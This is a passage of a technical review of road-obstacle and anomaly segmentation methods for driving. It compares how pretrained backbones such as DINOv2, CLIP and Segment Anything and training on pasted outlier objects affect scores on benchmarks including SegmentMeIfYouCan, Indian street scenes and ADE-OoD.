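where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A clear road pixel with ℓ = 4 scores 0.02, and a pixel on a box with ℓ = −4 scores 0.98.

The result depends heavily on how the prompt describes the road. On SOS, a set of street videos with obstacles, a single road point gave an AP of 7.1. Three road points and two background points gave 18.9, and adding a box around the lower 70% of the image raised AP to 93.3. These positions assume a typical camera, and an obstacle close to the car may lie under one of the points meant to mark the road.

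On the Obstacle Track, the method reached an AP of 51.3, an FPR95 of 3.8 and a mean F1 of 43.2. Its AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown was 71.5. These results are respectable for a method with no training on street scenes, but PixOOD, which trains small components on Cityscapes, has a much higher AP on both sets. On the Anomaly Track, where many objects are away from the road, AP was 14.6, about half that of maximum softmax. The researchers acknowledge that they designed it only for obstacles on the road.

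### Road obstacles in video

SAM 2 can also process video, using a memory of earlier frames to follow an object. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, September 2025) tested it on four video datasets. The paper's baseline, CC-SAM2, keeps SAM 2 frozen and trains a new mask decoder with one output for each known class. The anomaly score is high where no known class has a high score. The table compares CC-SAM2 with EAM, which processes single images.

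| Dataset | CC-SAM2, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 | EAM, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, Germany | 57.8 / 6.2 / 14.7 | 7.3 / 93.3 / 46.7 |
| SOS, Germany | 79.2 / 3.7 / 28.1 | 71.8 / 64.4 / 28.8 |
| LidarSOD, India | 14.0 / 25.6 / 3.3 | 5.1 / 30.9 / 14.9 |
| Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle, China | 2.1 / 3.9 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 99.7 / 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 had the lowest FPR95 of the methods tested on each dataset. Its object-level scores were much weaker, so building on SAM 2 does not guarantee good outlines. The new decoder has to learn to outline whole classes such as road and vegetation, a different task from outlining one prompted object.

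The low FPR95 on the Chinese videos is also less impressive than it looks, because obstacles cover only about 0.02% of the pixels there. An FPR95 of 3.9 therefore means roughly 200 falsely flagged pixels for every obstacle pixel. The AP of 2.1 better reflects how unreliable the detections are.

The benefit of video in CC-SAM2 is unclear because Rai and colleagues did not report a single-frame version. They credit the use of several frames for the reduction in false alarms, but on SOS, AP fell from 65.3 with two frames to 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. They suggest that the frames, about a third of a second apart, may be too loosely related.

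The evidence is better that SAM 2 helps track an obstacle once another method has found it. Varghese and colleagues compare tracking results on SOS and on WOS, a dataset of moving obstacles such as dogs and rolling balls. UNO-SAM2, which uses SAM 2 to carry UNO's detections from frame to frame, had the best tracking accuracy on both datasets, with 0.44 on SOS and 0.37 on WOS, where 1 is perfect. However, it also uses future frames, which a moving car doesn't have.

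### SAM 3 and text prompts

SAM 3, released in 2025, takes the name of a concept as a prompt. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the model returns a mask and a confidence score for every instance of that concept in the image. The user no longer has to supply a location but must name the object, which is not possible when the object is unknown.

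*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) solves this by prompting SAM 3 with the names of known classes. An ordinary object detector first draws boxes and labels them. SAM 3 then searches the image for each predicted class. If it finds no object of that class in roughly the same place, the method marks the box as unknown. For example, if the detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM 3 finds no cow there, so the method marks the box as unknown.

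The method outperformed RONIN, the previous best method that needs no additional training, when street scenes from BDD100K were the known data. The test was not a road anomaly benchmark, because the unknown objects came from general photographs in COCO and OpenImages, and no image contained both known and unknown objects. It also scored only boxes that the detector had already drawn, so it did not measure how many unknown objects the detector missed.

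That omission matters on a road because SAM 3 only checks objects that have a box, so any debris the detector misses goes unchecked.

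## Comparisons that isolate the effect of pretraining

Entries on a leaderboard rarely differ in pretraining alone. UNO and PixOOD, for example, have different backbones, but UNO also classifies whole regions and trains on outliers, while PixOOD scores single patches and uses no outliers. UNO's lead on the Anomaly Track could come from any of these differences. To attribute a gain to pretraining, researchers have to change the backbone and keep the rest of the detector the same. A few papers do this, mostly as a side experiment while introducing a new method.

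### Foundation models and outlier exposure on the leaderboards

In the Obstacle Track table from the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the six entries with the highest AP all trained on outliers. Only two of them use a foundation model: UEM, which builds on DINOv2, and the likelihood-ratio method, which uses SAM segments. The other four (RbA, Mask2Anomaly, UNO and EAM) are variants of Mask2Former. PixOOD, in seventh place, is the best entry that did not train on outliers. Training on outliers does not guarantee a high rank, since PEBAL did so and has an AP of 5.0.

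The order changes on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the streets and the camera resemble those of Cityscapes. PixOOD and DaCUP, both without outliers, rank first and third there, while RbA with outliers ranks only seventh.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, September 2026) reports a newer comparison on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Its detector models the DINOv3 features of normal pixels, then uses SAM 3 to turn pixel scores into whole segments. FlowCLAS and ULRE, two other methods in the comparison, build on frozen features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

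| Method | Foundation model | Outliers in training | Obstacle Track, AP / FPR95 | Anomaly Track, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | DINOv3, SAM 3 | none | 95.5 / 0.04 | 95.9 / 4.1 |
| RbA | none | images | 95.1 / 0.1 | 94.5 / 4.6 |
| UEM | DINOv2 | images | 94.4 / 0.1 | 95.6 / 4.7 |
| FlowCLAS | DINOv2 | images | 94.2 / 0.1 | 94.3 / 6.6 |
| UNO | none | images | 93.2 / 0.2 | 96.3 / 2.0 |
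| EAM | none | images | 92.9 / 0.5 | 93.8 / 4.1 |
| Fine-tuned SAM (Zheng and colleagues) | SAM | images | 91.9 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 7.9 |
| ULRE | DINOv2 | images | 91.1 / 0.2 | 94.2 / 5.8 |
| PixOOD, conference version | DINOv2 | none | 88.9 / 0.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 |
| VL4AD with outlier prompts | CLIP | names only | 78.7 / 0.6 | 92.9 / 3.3 |

SAFe leads the Obstacle Track without outliers by only 0.4 points of AP. UNO still leads the Anomaly Track with a backbone pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. A method with a foundation model also has the lowest AP on each track, so using one does not by itself determine a method's rank.

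RbA's AP on the Obstacle Track is higher here than in its original paper, probably because the backbone is larger. Shoeb and colleagues list RbA among the methods that use Swin-L, whereas the main results in the original paper come from the smaller Swin-B.

Rankings on RoadAnomaly are harder to use. In the ranking that Nayal, Salloum and colleagues published in October 2025, OoDDINO is first and RbA second, but the top six omit UEM and VL4AD, whose published scores were high enough to be included.

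### UEM: the same detector on three backbones

*A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024) contains one of the clearest comparisons. Its method, UEM, adds a small "unknown estimation module" to a trained segmentation network. The backbone stays frozen throughout. The first stage trains a decoder and a classifier for the 19 known classes on Cityscapes. The second stage freezes these too and trains only the new module, on Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects.

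The module has two outputs for each pixel x. One estimates how well the pixel fits the pasted outliers, p_out(x), and the other how well it fits normal pixels in general, p_in(x). UEM combines them with the highest class score from the first stage, maxₖ Fₖ(x):

LLR(x) = log p_out(x) − log p_in(x) − maxₖ Fₖ(x).

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio with "unknown" in the numerator, so a high value indicates an anomaly. (PixOOD's ratio has "normal" in the numerator.) The last two terms are separate estimates of whether the pixel is normal, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the estimates.

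Suppose a pixel on a bus with a strange advertisement has log p_out = 2, log p_in = 1 and a highest class score of 9. Its LLR is 2 − 1 − 9 = −8. If the corresponding values for a pixel on a mattress are 3, −1 and 2, its LLR is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The outlier outputs alone are close, at 2 and 3, but the ratio separates the two pixels because the segmentation network recognises the bus.

Nayal and colleagues trained this system with Swin-B, CLIP and the base-sized DINOv2 as backbones. The table gives known-class accuracy as mean IoU on Cityscapes over the 19 classes.

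| Backbone | Pretraining | Known-class accuracy | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | labelled images | 81.6 | 65.4 / 28.0 | 43.5 / 18.9 |
| CLIP | images and text | 77.8 | 87.8 / 10.8 | 55.8 / 4.1 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 82.8 | 92.9 / 9.0 | 79.0 / 1.6 |

(The paper's own backbone table prints DINOv2's AP on Fishyscapes as 64.0. Three other tables in the paper give 79.0, and 64.0 is the size of a gain reported in one of them, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.)

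Swin-B and DINOv2 label the known street-scene classes almost equally well, but DINOv2's AP on RoadAnomaly is 27 points higher. CLIP is the worst of the three on the known classes, yet it still easily beats Swin-B on anomalies. Accuracy on the known classes therefore does not explain the differences. Nayal and colleagues attribute them to the larger and more diverse pretraining data of CLIP and DINOv2. The number of images cannot be the whole explanation, since CLIP was trained on far more than DINOv2.

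The table compares the three sets of features without adapting them, which also puts Swin-B at a disadvantage. Swin-B can evidently support a good detector once its weights are adapted to street scenes. In the original RbA paper, a Swin-B trained further on Cityscapes reached APs of 85.4 and 70.8 on the same two sets, also with COCO outliers.

A second experiment reverses the question by putting DINOv2 under two older scoring methods.

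| Scoring method | RoadAnomaly, original backbone | RoadAnomaly, DINOv2 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, original backbone | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, AP / FPR95 | 45.1 / 44.6 | 93.0 / 7.1 | 58.8 / 4.8 | 51.1 / 2.9 |
| RbA, AP / FPR95 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 89.4 / 11.0 | 70.8 / 6.3 | 49.8 / 4.6 |
| UEM, AP / FPR95 | – | 92.9 / 9.0 | – | 79.0 / 1.6 |

With DINOv2, PEBAL does as well as UEM on RoadAnomaly, so the likelihood ratio contributes little to UEM's result there. On the small objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, however, both older methods, PEBAL and RbA, lose AP with DINOv2, and UEM leads them by about 28 points. Nayal and colleagues suggest that RbA does worse because its score depends on Mask2Former's specialised queries, which the new network doesn't have. If so, switching RbA to DINOv2 removes those queries as well as the original backbone.

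### SAFe: one architecture with two kinds of pretraining

UEM's three backbones differ in both architecture and pretraining. Delić and colleagues kept the architecture fixed by testing ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, with weights trained on ImageNet labels and with DINOv3 weights. They used no outliers, so the result reflects only how well a model of normal features works on each backbone.

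That model is a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a feature vector z into a new vector u through a series of reversible steps. Training shapes the steps so that the vectors of each known class y form a simple bell-shaped cloud. Because the flow keeps track of how much each step stretches or compresses the space, it can compute an exact density for the original vector:

log p(z | y) = log p(u | y) + Σ log s,

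where the s are the stretching factors of the individual steps. SAFe averages the densities over the 19 classes, weighted by how common each class is, and treats a low result as a sign of an anomaly.

The scores below are averages over RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and Fishyscapes Static, which has artificially inserted objects. All the scores come from a single flow, without SAM 3.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Mean AP / FPR95 |
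|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 51.9 / 17.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DINOv3 | 68.7 / 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | DINOv3 | 68.2 / 8.6 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet labels | 27.6 / 36.6 |
| ViT-L | DINOv2 | 74.3 / 8.8 |
| ViT-L | DINOv3 | 77.5 / 3.4 |

With the architecture fixed, switching from ImageNet pretraining to DINOv3 raised AP by almost 17 points and more than halved FPR95. The smaller ConvNeXt-B did nearly as well as ConvNeXt-L, so network size hardly mattered. The pretraining comparison is the best evidence that pretraining itself improves frozen features for the task. It does not show which part of pretraining is responsible, because DINOv3 uses different images and also learns without labels.

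Swin-L is by far the worst backbone in this table, yet UNO uses it and leads the Anomaly Track. The difference is that UNO trains the network on street scenes and outliers. Broad pretraining seems to matter much less when the whole detector is trained than when the backbone stays frozen.

SAFe's place on the leaderboard also depends on SAM 3. The full system combines flows on ViT and ConvNeXt features, averages the anomaly scores within SAM 3's masks, and then lowers the score wherever SAM 3 finds "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky". On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the SAM 3 steps raised SAFe's AP from 60.4 to 81.3, but FPR95 rose from 2.5 to 11.0. The same steps raised PixOOD's AP there from 40.6 to 73.1 and UNO's from 81.8 to 89.1. On RoadAnomaly, they improved PixOOD by 11 points and UNO by only 0.1. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, and SAM 3 accounts for three quarters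 of that.

### VL4AD: ImageNet against image-text pretraining

VL4AD (Zhong et al.) compares ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-22K with the CLIP version, both under a Mask2Former decoder and without outlier prompts. It repeats each run three times. The last three rows add the synonyms and merged classes that VL4AD applies at test time.

| Version | RoadAnomaly, AP / FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Known-class accuracy |
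|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22K, backbone trained further | 55.8 / 31.8 | 61.3 / 10.7 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-22K, backbone frozen | 62.9 / 27.4 | 41.8 / 9.3 | 79.7 |
| CLIP, frozen | 72.3 / 43.8 | 70.6 / 9.1 | 77.1 |
| CLIP with merged classes | 75.9 / 15.3 | 74.5 / 4.2 | – |
| CLIP with synonyms | 86.1 / 14.4 | 70.4 / 9.8 | 77.9 |
| CLIP with both | 88.9 / 6.4 | 73.7 / 3.9 | – |

CLIP pretraining raised AP on RoadAnomaly by 9 points over the frozen ImageNet version, but worsened FPR95 from 27.4 to 43.8. Using the merged classes lowered FPR95 to 15.3. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, CLIP improved AP without a similar increase in FPR95.

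The synonyms added 14 points on RoadAnomaly, more than the change of pretraining did. But this gain also depends on pretraining, because a network without a text encoder cannot use synonyms. CLIP therefore makes it possible to correct the description of a known class in words, in addition to any advantage in its visual features.

Freezing the ImageNet backbone helped on RoadAnomaly and hurt on Fishyscapes, but the runs varied a lot. The paper gives a margin of about ±6 points for AP on RoadAnomaly and almost ±14 points for the frozen version on Fishyscapes, so small differences between the first two rows mean little.

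Other things changed along with the pretraining. The CLIP version classifies masks by comparing them with text and uses the frozen encoder's own class probabilities, while the ImageNet version has a standard classifier. CLIP was also trained on far more data than ImageNet-22K contains. In every version, the decoder first trained on labelled COCO scenes, which include animals, so every detector in the comparison had already trained on animals.

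### A study without an advantage for DINOv2

Not every comparison favours foundation models. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) put the same type of Mask2Former decoder on ResNet-50, Swin-B and the base-sized DINOv2, and trained it on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes. They measured how well the networks' uncertainty identified images with an inserted unknown object and images the network had labelled badly, and how closely the networks' confidence matched their accuracy.

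No backbone was consistently best. Smith and Ferrie contrast this with the BRAVO challenge on the reliability of segmentation networks, where foundation models dominated the rankings. They did not find the same dominance or the same robustness on unfamiliar data.

The study bears only indirectly on road anomaly benchmarks because its test for unknown objects compared the uncertainty of a whole image with and without the object, rather than identifying the object's pixels. Smith and Ferrie also had difficulty training the DINOv2 version, which may have worsened its results. Still, their decoder was strong and widely used, and the result suggests that DINOv2 does not improve every detector that adopts it. Newer weights do not always help either. When de Martino and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3 in PixOOD, AP on the road fell from 87.5 to 78.9.

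### One backbone, several scores

Detectors with the same pretrained DINOv2 backbone get different results, which suggests that pretraining does not account for most of their performance. Shoeb and colleagues trained a segmentation network on DINOv2 features and applied three simple scores to it. Maximum logit treats a pixel as anomalous if its highest raw class score is low. Softmax entropy treats it as anomalous if the class probabilities are spread out. "Maximized entropy" also uses that spread, but only after training the network to give evenly spread probabilities to COCO objects.

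| Score on DINOv2 features | Outliers in training | Obstacle Track, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | none | 42.7 / 4.3 / 15.0 | 36.9 / 14.9 / 30.4 |
| Maximum logit | none | 42.7 / 4.3 / 21.9 | 60.2 / 12.9 / 41.3 |
| Maximized entropy | COCO objects | 81.5 / 1.0 / 38.9 | 85.4 / 1.2 / 58.8 |
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | none | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |
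| UEM | COCO objects | 94.4 / 0.1 / 43.3 | 81.0 / 1.5 / 46.5 |

With the same family of pretrained features, AP on the Obstacle Track ranges from 42.7 to 94.4, a wider spread than any gap between backbones in UEM's table. The features contain enough information to find most of the obstacles, but a simple score achieves less than half of the highest AP.

The order is not stable across test sets. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, maximized entropy has the highest AP and mean F1, and UEM falls behind it. (The identical APs of the first two scores on the Obstacle Track are also suspicious, given that the same scores are 23 points apart on the other set. One of them may be a copying error.)

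PixOOD uses the large DINOv2 with an enlarged feature grid and no decoder, and its result comes from the road-class variant. UEM uses the base-sized DINOv2 with a decoder that merges several layers, and it processes each image in overlapping windows. UEM's result on the Obstacle Track comes from a version with linear classifiers, but its backbone table uses a version that models each known class as a mixture of Gaussians.

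Softmax entropy and maximized entropy make a much cleaner comparison, since they differ mainly in maximized entropy's training on COCO objects. That training raised AP by 39 points on the Obstacle Track and by 49 on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

The DINOv2 version of maximized entropy can also be roughly compared with the original, which used an older convolutional backbone. The original reached an AP of 85.1 on the Obstacle Track, slightly above the DINOv2 version, and 77.9 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, clearly below it. The original also used a second model to remove likely false alarms, and Shoeb and colleagues left that model out of their test. Even so, outlier exposure had already given a conventional backbone most of the DINOv2 version's performance.

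### How the detector learns from outliers

A further study changed only the way a detector learns from outliers. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ULRE, which estimates a likelihood ratio without modelling either distribution. A small classifier learns to tell normal features from those of pasted COCO objects. If P is its probability that a pixel is an outlier, and training gives both groups equal weight, then

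p_out(x) / p_in(x) = P / (1 − P).

An ordinary classifier can be confidently wrong about features unlike anything in its training data. ULRE's classifier instead outputs two amounts of evidence, e_out and e_in, and its score is

r = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1).

With invented values, a pixel that resembles the pasted objects might have outlier evidence of 40 and normal evidence of 0, for a score of 41. Familiar road might have 0 and 200, for a score of about 0.005. An object unlike both groups might have 0.5 and 0.2, for a score of 1.25, which indicates uncertainty but is still far above the road's score. An ordinary classifier could rate the same object 99% outlier or 99% normal, depending on which side of its dividing line the features fall.

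Hölle and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on the same frozen DINOv2 features with the same small network. The evidence-based classifier did better on all five test sets. Its AP was 91.1 versus 86.6 on the Obstacle Track and 80.9 versus 73.7 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where its FPR95 was 1.2 versus 6.6. LostAndFound-NoKnown contains boxes and pallets, which differ considerably from the COCO objects used in training.

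The paper reports that ULRE has the lowest average FPR95 among leading methods, 2.5 over five sets. Its table lists an average of 3.5 for UNO, but the four UNO scores in that table average 2.4, and ULRE averages 2.8 on the same four sets. The comparison between the two classifiers does not depend on this discrepancy and is the more informative result.

Hölle and colleagues also tested which of DINOv2's 24 layers to use. Features from layers 1, 6 and 12 worked poorly, presumably because they describe edges and textures more than objects. Layers 16 and 21 worked best, ahead of the last layer. They measured this on only the 10 public images of the Anomaly Track.

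In SAFe, by contrast, the last layer of the DINOv3 transformer gave a mean AP of 77.5, compared with 65.1 for a layer about three quarters of the way through, and combining the two did not help. SAFe and ULRE use different models, and their detectors also differ, since SAFe models normal features while ULRE learns from outliers. A backbone comparison that takes features from one fixed layer may therefore underrate some backbones.

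### Does outlier exposure still help?

UEM's experiments also show what outliers add to each backbone. For each test set, the first column uses only the density of the known classes, which requires no outliers. The second uses only the module's outlier output, and the third uses the full ratio.

| Backbone | RoadAnomaly AP: no outliers | outlier output | ratio | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP: no outliers | outlier output | ratio |
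|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 32.3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 38.3 | 43.5 |
| CLIP | 50.7 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 13.3 | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| DINOv2 | 64.8 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 15.0 | 63.5 | 79.0 |

On RoadAnomaly, DINOv2 without outlier exposure does about as well as Swin-B with it, and using both DINOv2 and outlier exposure improves results far more than using either alone. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, outlier exposure helps much more than better pretraining. DINOv2 alone raises AP from 5.5 to 15.0, while outlier exposure alone raises it to 43.5. The gain from outlier exposure is also largest with the best backbone, so broad pretraining has not made it redundant in this system.

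Part of the gain that Nayal and colleagues got from COCO objects may reflect a weak starting point. On RoadAnomaly, the density score on DINOv2 has an AP of 64.8. PixOOD's unified variant reaches 84.1 on the same features, and SAFe reaches 89.7 before SAM 3 is applied. Both use larger backbones and no outliers. A better description of what is normal can evidently replace much of the gain from COCO objects, and SAFe's leaderboard results also support this.

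Outlier exposure lowers accuracy on known classes when it changes the segmentation network. In the DINOv2 experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, this accuracy fell by about 2 points from 83. Elsewhere in the survey, they report losses of 1.6 points for maximized entropy and 2.5 for RbA. A car meets known objects far more often than unknown ones, so even a small loss affects most of its driving. Nayal and colleagues found the problem worse with DINOv2, which needed careful adjustment to limit the loss. UEM and ULRE avoid it by freezing the segmentation network. UEM's module has 788,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 101 million in the network it extends.

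### Are the objects still unknown?

Shoeb and colleagues raise a more basic objection by asking whether outliers are still out of distribution once a model has trained on them. Outlier exposure turns the unknown into something close to a twentieth class, so a good benchmark score may show only that the test objects resemble the training outliers.

The usual defence, which the survey also describes, is that a model trained on enough different examples may learn a general notion of an object as something compact that stands out from the road, and can then apply it to things it has never seen. The disagreement is therefore about how far detection extends beyond the categories in the outlier set.

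Some evidence supports the defence. Maximized entropy gained 49 points on LostAndFound-NoKnown from pasted COCO objects, although these look quite different from the boxes and pallets in that benchmark. A detector that had only memorised the outlier categories should have gained much less. This argument is weaker on RoadAnomaly, because COCO and the test images both contain many animals.

A direct test would be to remove all animals from the pasted objects and then measure how well the detector finds animals. The survey notes that few studies examine how the choice of outliers affects detection, and Nayal and colleagues leave that question to future work.

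The backbone comparison suggests that UEM's general representation of objects may come from the pretrained backbone. Trained with the same kind of COCO cutouts, UEM reached an AP of 43.5 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found with Swin-B and 79.0 with DINOv2. A module with so few parameters is unlikely to learn what objects in general look like from cutouts alone. DINOv2's features probably already separate objects from their surroundings, and the module learns from the cutouts which differences to use. If so, UEM's success on an unfamiliar object depends on how DINOv2 represents that object, and therefore partly on the content of the pretraining images.

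## Tests on other roads, other domains and the whole scene

Most of the detectors described so far learned what is normal from Cityscapes, which shows European cities in daylight. Several benchmarks ignore everything outside the road. Since 2024, researchers have tested detectors on images from other countries and cameras, in different weather and in other kinds of scene, and have evaluated them on the whole image as well as on the road alone.

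### Indian streets

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř et al., 2025) introduced ISSU, a dataset of Indian street scenes. When a detector trained on Cityscapes fails on a photograph from elsewhere, the cause may be the anomaly or the unfamiliar street. Researchers can use ISSU to separate these causes because it includes 3,436 anomaly-free training images from Indian roads, labelled with the 19 known classes. They can train a detector on these images ("in-domain") or on Cityscapes ("cross-domain") and test both versions on the same scenes.

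The static test set has 980 images, collected the same way as the training images. The temporal set has 1,140 labelled frames from short clips filmed with a consumer dashcam. The anomalies include tyres, bins, water tanks, animals, traffic cones, fruit from roadside stalls, heaps of sand and deep potholes. They all lie on the road or within two metres of it.

Laskar and colleagues label unknown objects farther away as void, which excludes them from the scores. They do the same with auto-rickshaws, which fit none of the known classes but are common in Indian traffic. A detector that flags every auto-rickshaw therefore loses no points, even though its frequent false alarms would make it unusable there.

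The table gives AP / FPR95 on the static set. The scores for PixOOD's unified variant come from Vojíř and colleagues. The cross-domain scores for DaCUP come from the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*.

| Detector | Outliers in training | Road, trained on Cityscapes | Road, trained in India | Whole image, trained on Cityscapes | Whole image, trained in India |
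|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | none | 92.3 / 5.1 | 93.1 / 4.3 | 2.4 / 65.3 | 2.4 / 64.7 |
| PixOOD, unified | none | 74.2 / 19.9 | 79.7 / 13.1 | 26.6 / 50.0 | 50.5 / 28.6 |
| DaCUP | none | 86.0 / 9.2 | 85.5 / 100 | 5.2 / 50.7 | 5.4 / 100 |
| RbA | none | 62.4 / 99.1 | 92.7 / 77.5 | 43.3 / 97.3 | 75.7 / 73.4 |
| RbA | yes | 76.1 / 68.9 | 95.8 / 1.7 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 79.1 / 3.9 |
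| UNO | yes | 66.3 / 90.8 | 94.0 / 1.2 | 55.5 / 93.0 | 71.4 / 3.0 |

On the road, the road-class variant of PixOOD performs almost as well when trained on European images as when trained on Indian ones. RbA and UNO are slightly better than PixOOD when trained on Indian images, but far worse when trained on Cityscapes.

PixOOD transfers well partly because road surfaces look much the same everywhere, and unfamiliar shops and vehicles there do not affect the road-class variant's score. DaCUP also models only the road, and it transfers well, with an AP of 86.0, despite using an older convolutional network. PixOOD's unified variant uses the same DINOv2 features as the road-class variant but reaches only 74.2. Modelling the road itself therefore seems to explain much of the successful transfer. DINOv2 may explain some of PixOOD's lead over DaCUP, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

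RbA and UNO fail because they score some anomalies as completely normal. On the whole image, both catch 79% of anomaly pixels at a threshold that flags 5% of normal pixels, but catching 95% requires flagging most of the scene. Vojíř and colleagues report that detectors based on Mask2Former miss some objects entirely, especially thin ones, whereas PixOOD can find them because it evaluates small patches separately.

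When the whole image is evaluated, RbA's AP is more than twice that of PixOOD's unified variant. Training on Cityscapes instead of Indian streets lowers RbA's AP by 23 points and PixOOD's by 24, so the unfamiliar surroundings don't explain the gap. RbA leads by almost 30 points with either training set.

Laskar and colleagues attribute the weakness of pixel-level methods to scattered false alarms, which arise because these methods do not group pixels into objects. Busy streets give them more chances to make such errors. Anomalies cover only about 2% of the image, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the normal pixels can outnumber the true detections and lower AP.

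The ranking also depends on the measure. PixOOD's unified variant has a lower FPR95 than RbA on the whole image (50.0 compared with 80.7), but neither would be usable at the threshold that detects 95% of anomaly pixels. There are about 41 normal pixels for every anomaly pixel, so an FPR95 of 50 means roughly 20 false alarms per anomaly pixel.

### Cameras, light and size

The dashcam clips are harder even for detectors trained on Indian data. Within the road area, AP falls from 95.8 to 57.2 for RbA with outliers and from 94.0 to 56.1 for UNO. PixOOD's road-class variant drops less, from 93.1 to 83.1, and scores 84.3 when trained on Cityscapes instead.

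Laskar and colleagues attribute the losses to the dashcam's lower quality. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because the clips show different scenes and about 24% of the frames were taken in poor light or bad weather, compared with 13% of the static images.

Poor light alone is a serious problem. When models trained on data from India are evaluated over the whole image on the static set, the AP of PixOOD's per-class variant falls from 34.2 by day to 5.6 in low light, a category that includes rain and fog. RbA with outliers loses only 4 points of AP, but its FPR95 rises from 3.4 to 74.4. It still finds most anomalies in low light but misses the hard ones completely.

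Results also depend on the size of the object. The table gives F1 by anomaly size on the static set, again computed over the whole image and after training on data from India.

| Size of anomaly | PixOOD, per class | RbA with outliers | UNO with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 22.4 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| Small | 43.6 | 32.7 | 51.1 |
| Large | 51.2 | 71.4 | 77.8 |
| Very large | 20.3 | 69.9 | 68.3 |

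PixOOD beats RbA on the smaller objects but segments the largest ones as separate pieces. UNO beats PixOOD at every size, so frozen DINOv2 features are not inherently better for small objects.

DINOv2 did not make PixOOD unusually robust on the known classes either. Switching the training data from India to Cityscapes lowered PixOOD's accuracy on the 19 classes by 9.5 points, compared with 5.6 for UNO and 15.4 for RbA with outliers. PixOOD is the only detector in the study that uses one of the three main foundation models, so ISSU does not test how the same change of country would affect CLIP or Segment Anything.

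### A hundred and fifty known classes

Galesso and colleagues moved beyond road scenes with ADE-OoD, a benchmark of 111 indoor and outdoor photographs. The known classes are the 150 categories of ADE20K, such as computer, river and streetlight. The anomalies include kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets. They chose images in which the anomaly was unambiguous, so the difficulty comes mainly from the variety of normal things.

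They introduced the benchmark together with DOoD, the diffusion-based detector that judges a patch by how well a small network estimates noise added to its features. DOoD starts with the feature vector x of one patch. It adds random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ is close to 1 for a small amount of noise and falls as the amount grows. DOoD's network then estimates the noise. If ε̂ is its estimate, the anomaly score is

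sₜ = −(ε̂ · ε) / (‖ε̂‖ ‖ε‖),

the negative cosine similarity between the estimated noise and the true noise.

If the true noise is (1, 0), an estimate of (0.9, 0.1) for a patch of wall scores −0.99, and an estimate of (0.3, 0.8) for a patch of kite scores −0.35. The higher score means the kite patch is more anomalous. DOoD sums these scores over 25 small noise levels, giving more weight to the larger levels, and averages the result with the segmentation network's uncertainty.

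When Galesso and colleagues used a network that also took neighbouring patches as input, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 84.7 to 67.3. DOoD reached an AP of 90.8 on the Anomaly Track without outliers, but 64.3 on the Obstacle Track. Low-resolution features are a handicap on the Obstacle Track for both DOoD and cDNP.

| Method | ADE-OoD, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|
| RbA | 66.8 / 82.4 |
| DOoD | 63.0 / 36.5 |
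| cDNP | 62.4 / 39.2 |
| Maskomaly | 28.2 / 82.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 18.2 / 86.5 |

DOoD does much worse among 150 classes than on RoadAnomaly, where it had an AP of 88.6 and an FPR95 of 13.1 with the same type of segmentation network. Mask2Anomaly gets worse by the most because it looks for anomalies mainly among foreground objects, which helps on roads but fails elsewhere. RbA has the highest AP, but its FPR95 is above 80, as on ISSU, which again suggests that it treats some anomalies as normal.

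Nayal, Salloum and colleagues' 2025 clustering method, built on InternImage, reached 48.8 and 69.4, behind the leading methods of 2024. None of the methods in the table uses DINOv2, CLIP or Segment Anything to detect anomalies. So far, researchers have used ADE-OoD mostly to test whether scoring rules developed for roads still work when more kinds of things count as normal, and much less to test whether broad pretraining helps.

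### Whole frames and railways

In their July 2026 study of real-time PixOOD, De Martino and colleagues replaced the large DINOv2 with the smallest version and also tried the newer DINOv3. They trained both on Cityscapes and tested them on full-resolution LostAndFound images.

| Backbone | Road only, AP / FPR95 | Whole frame, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
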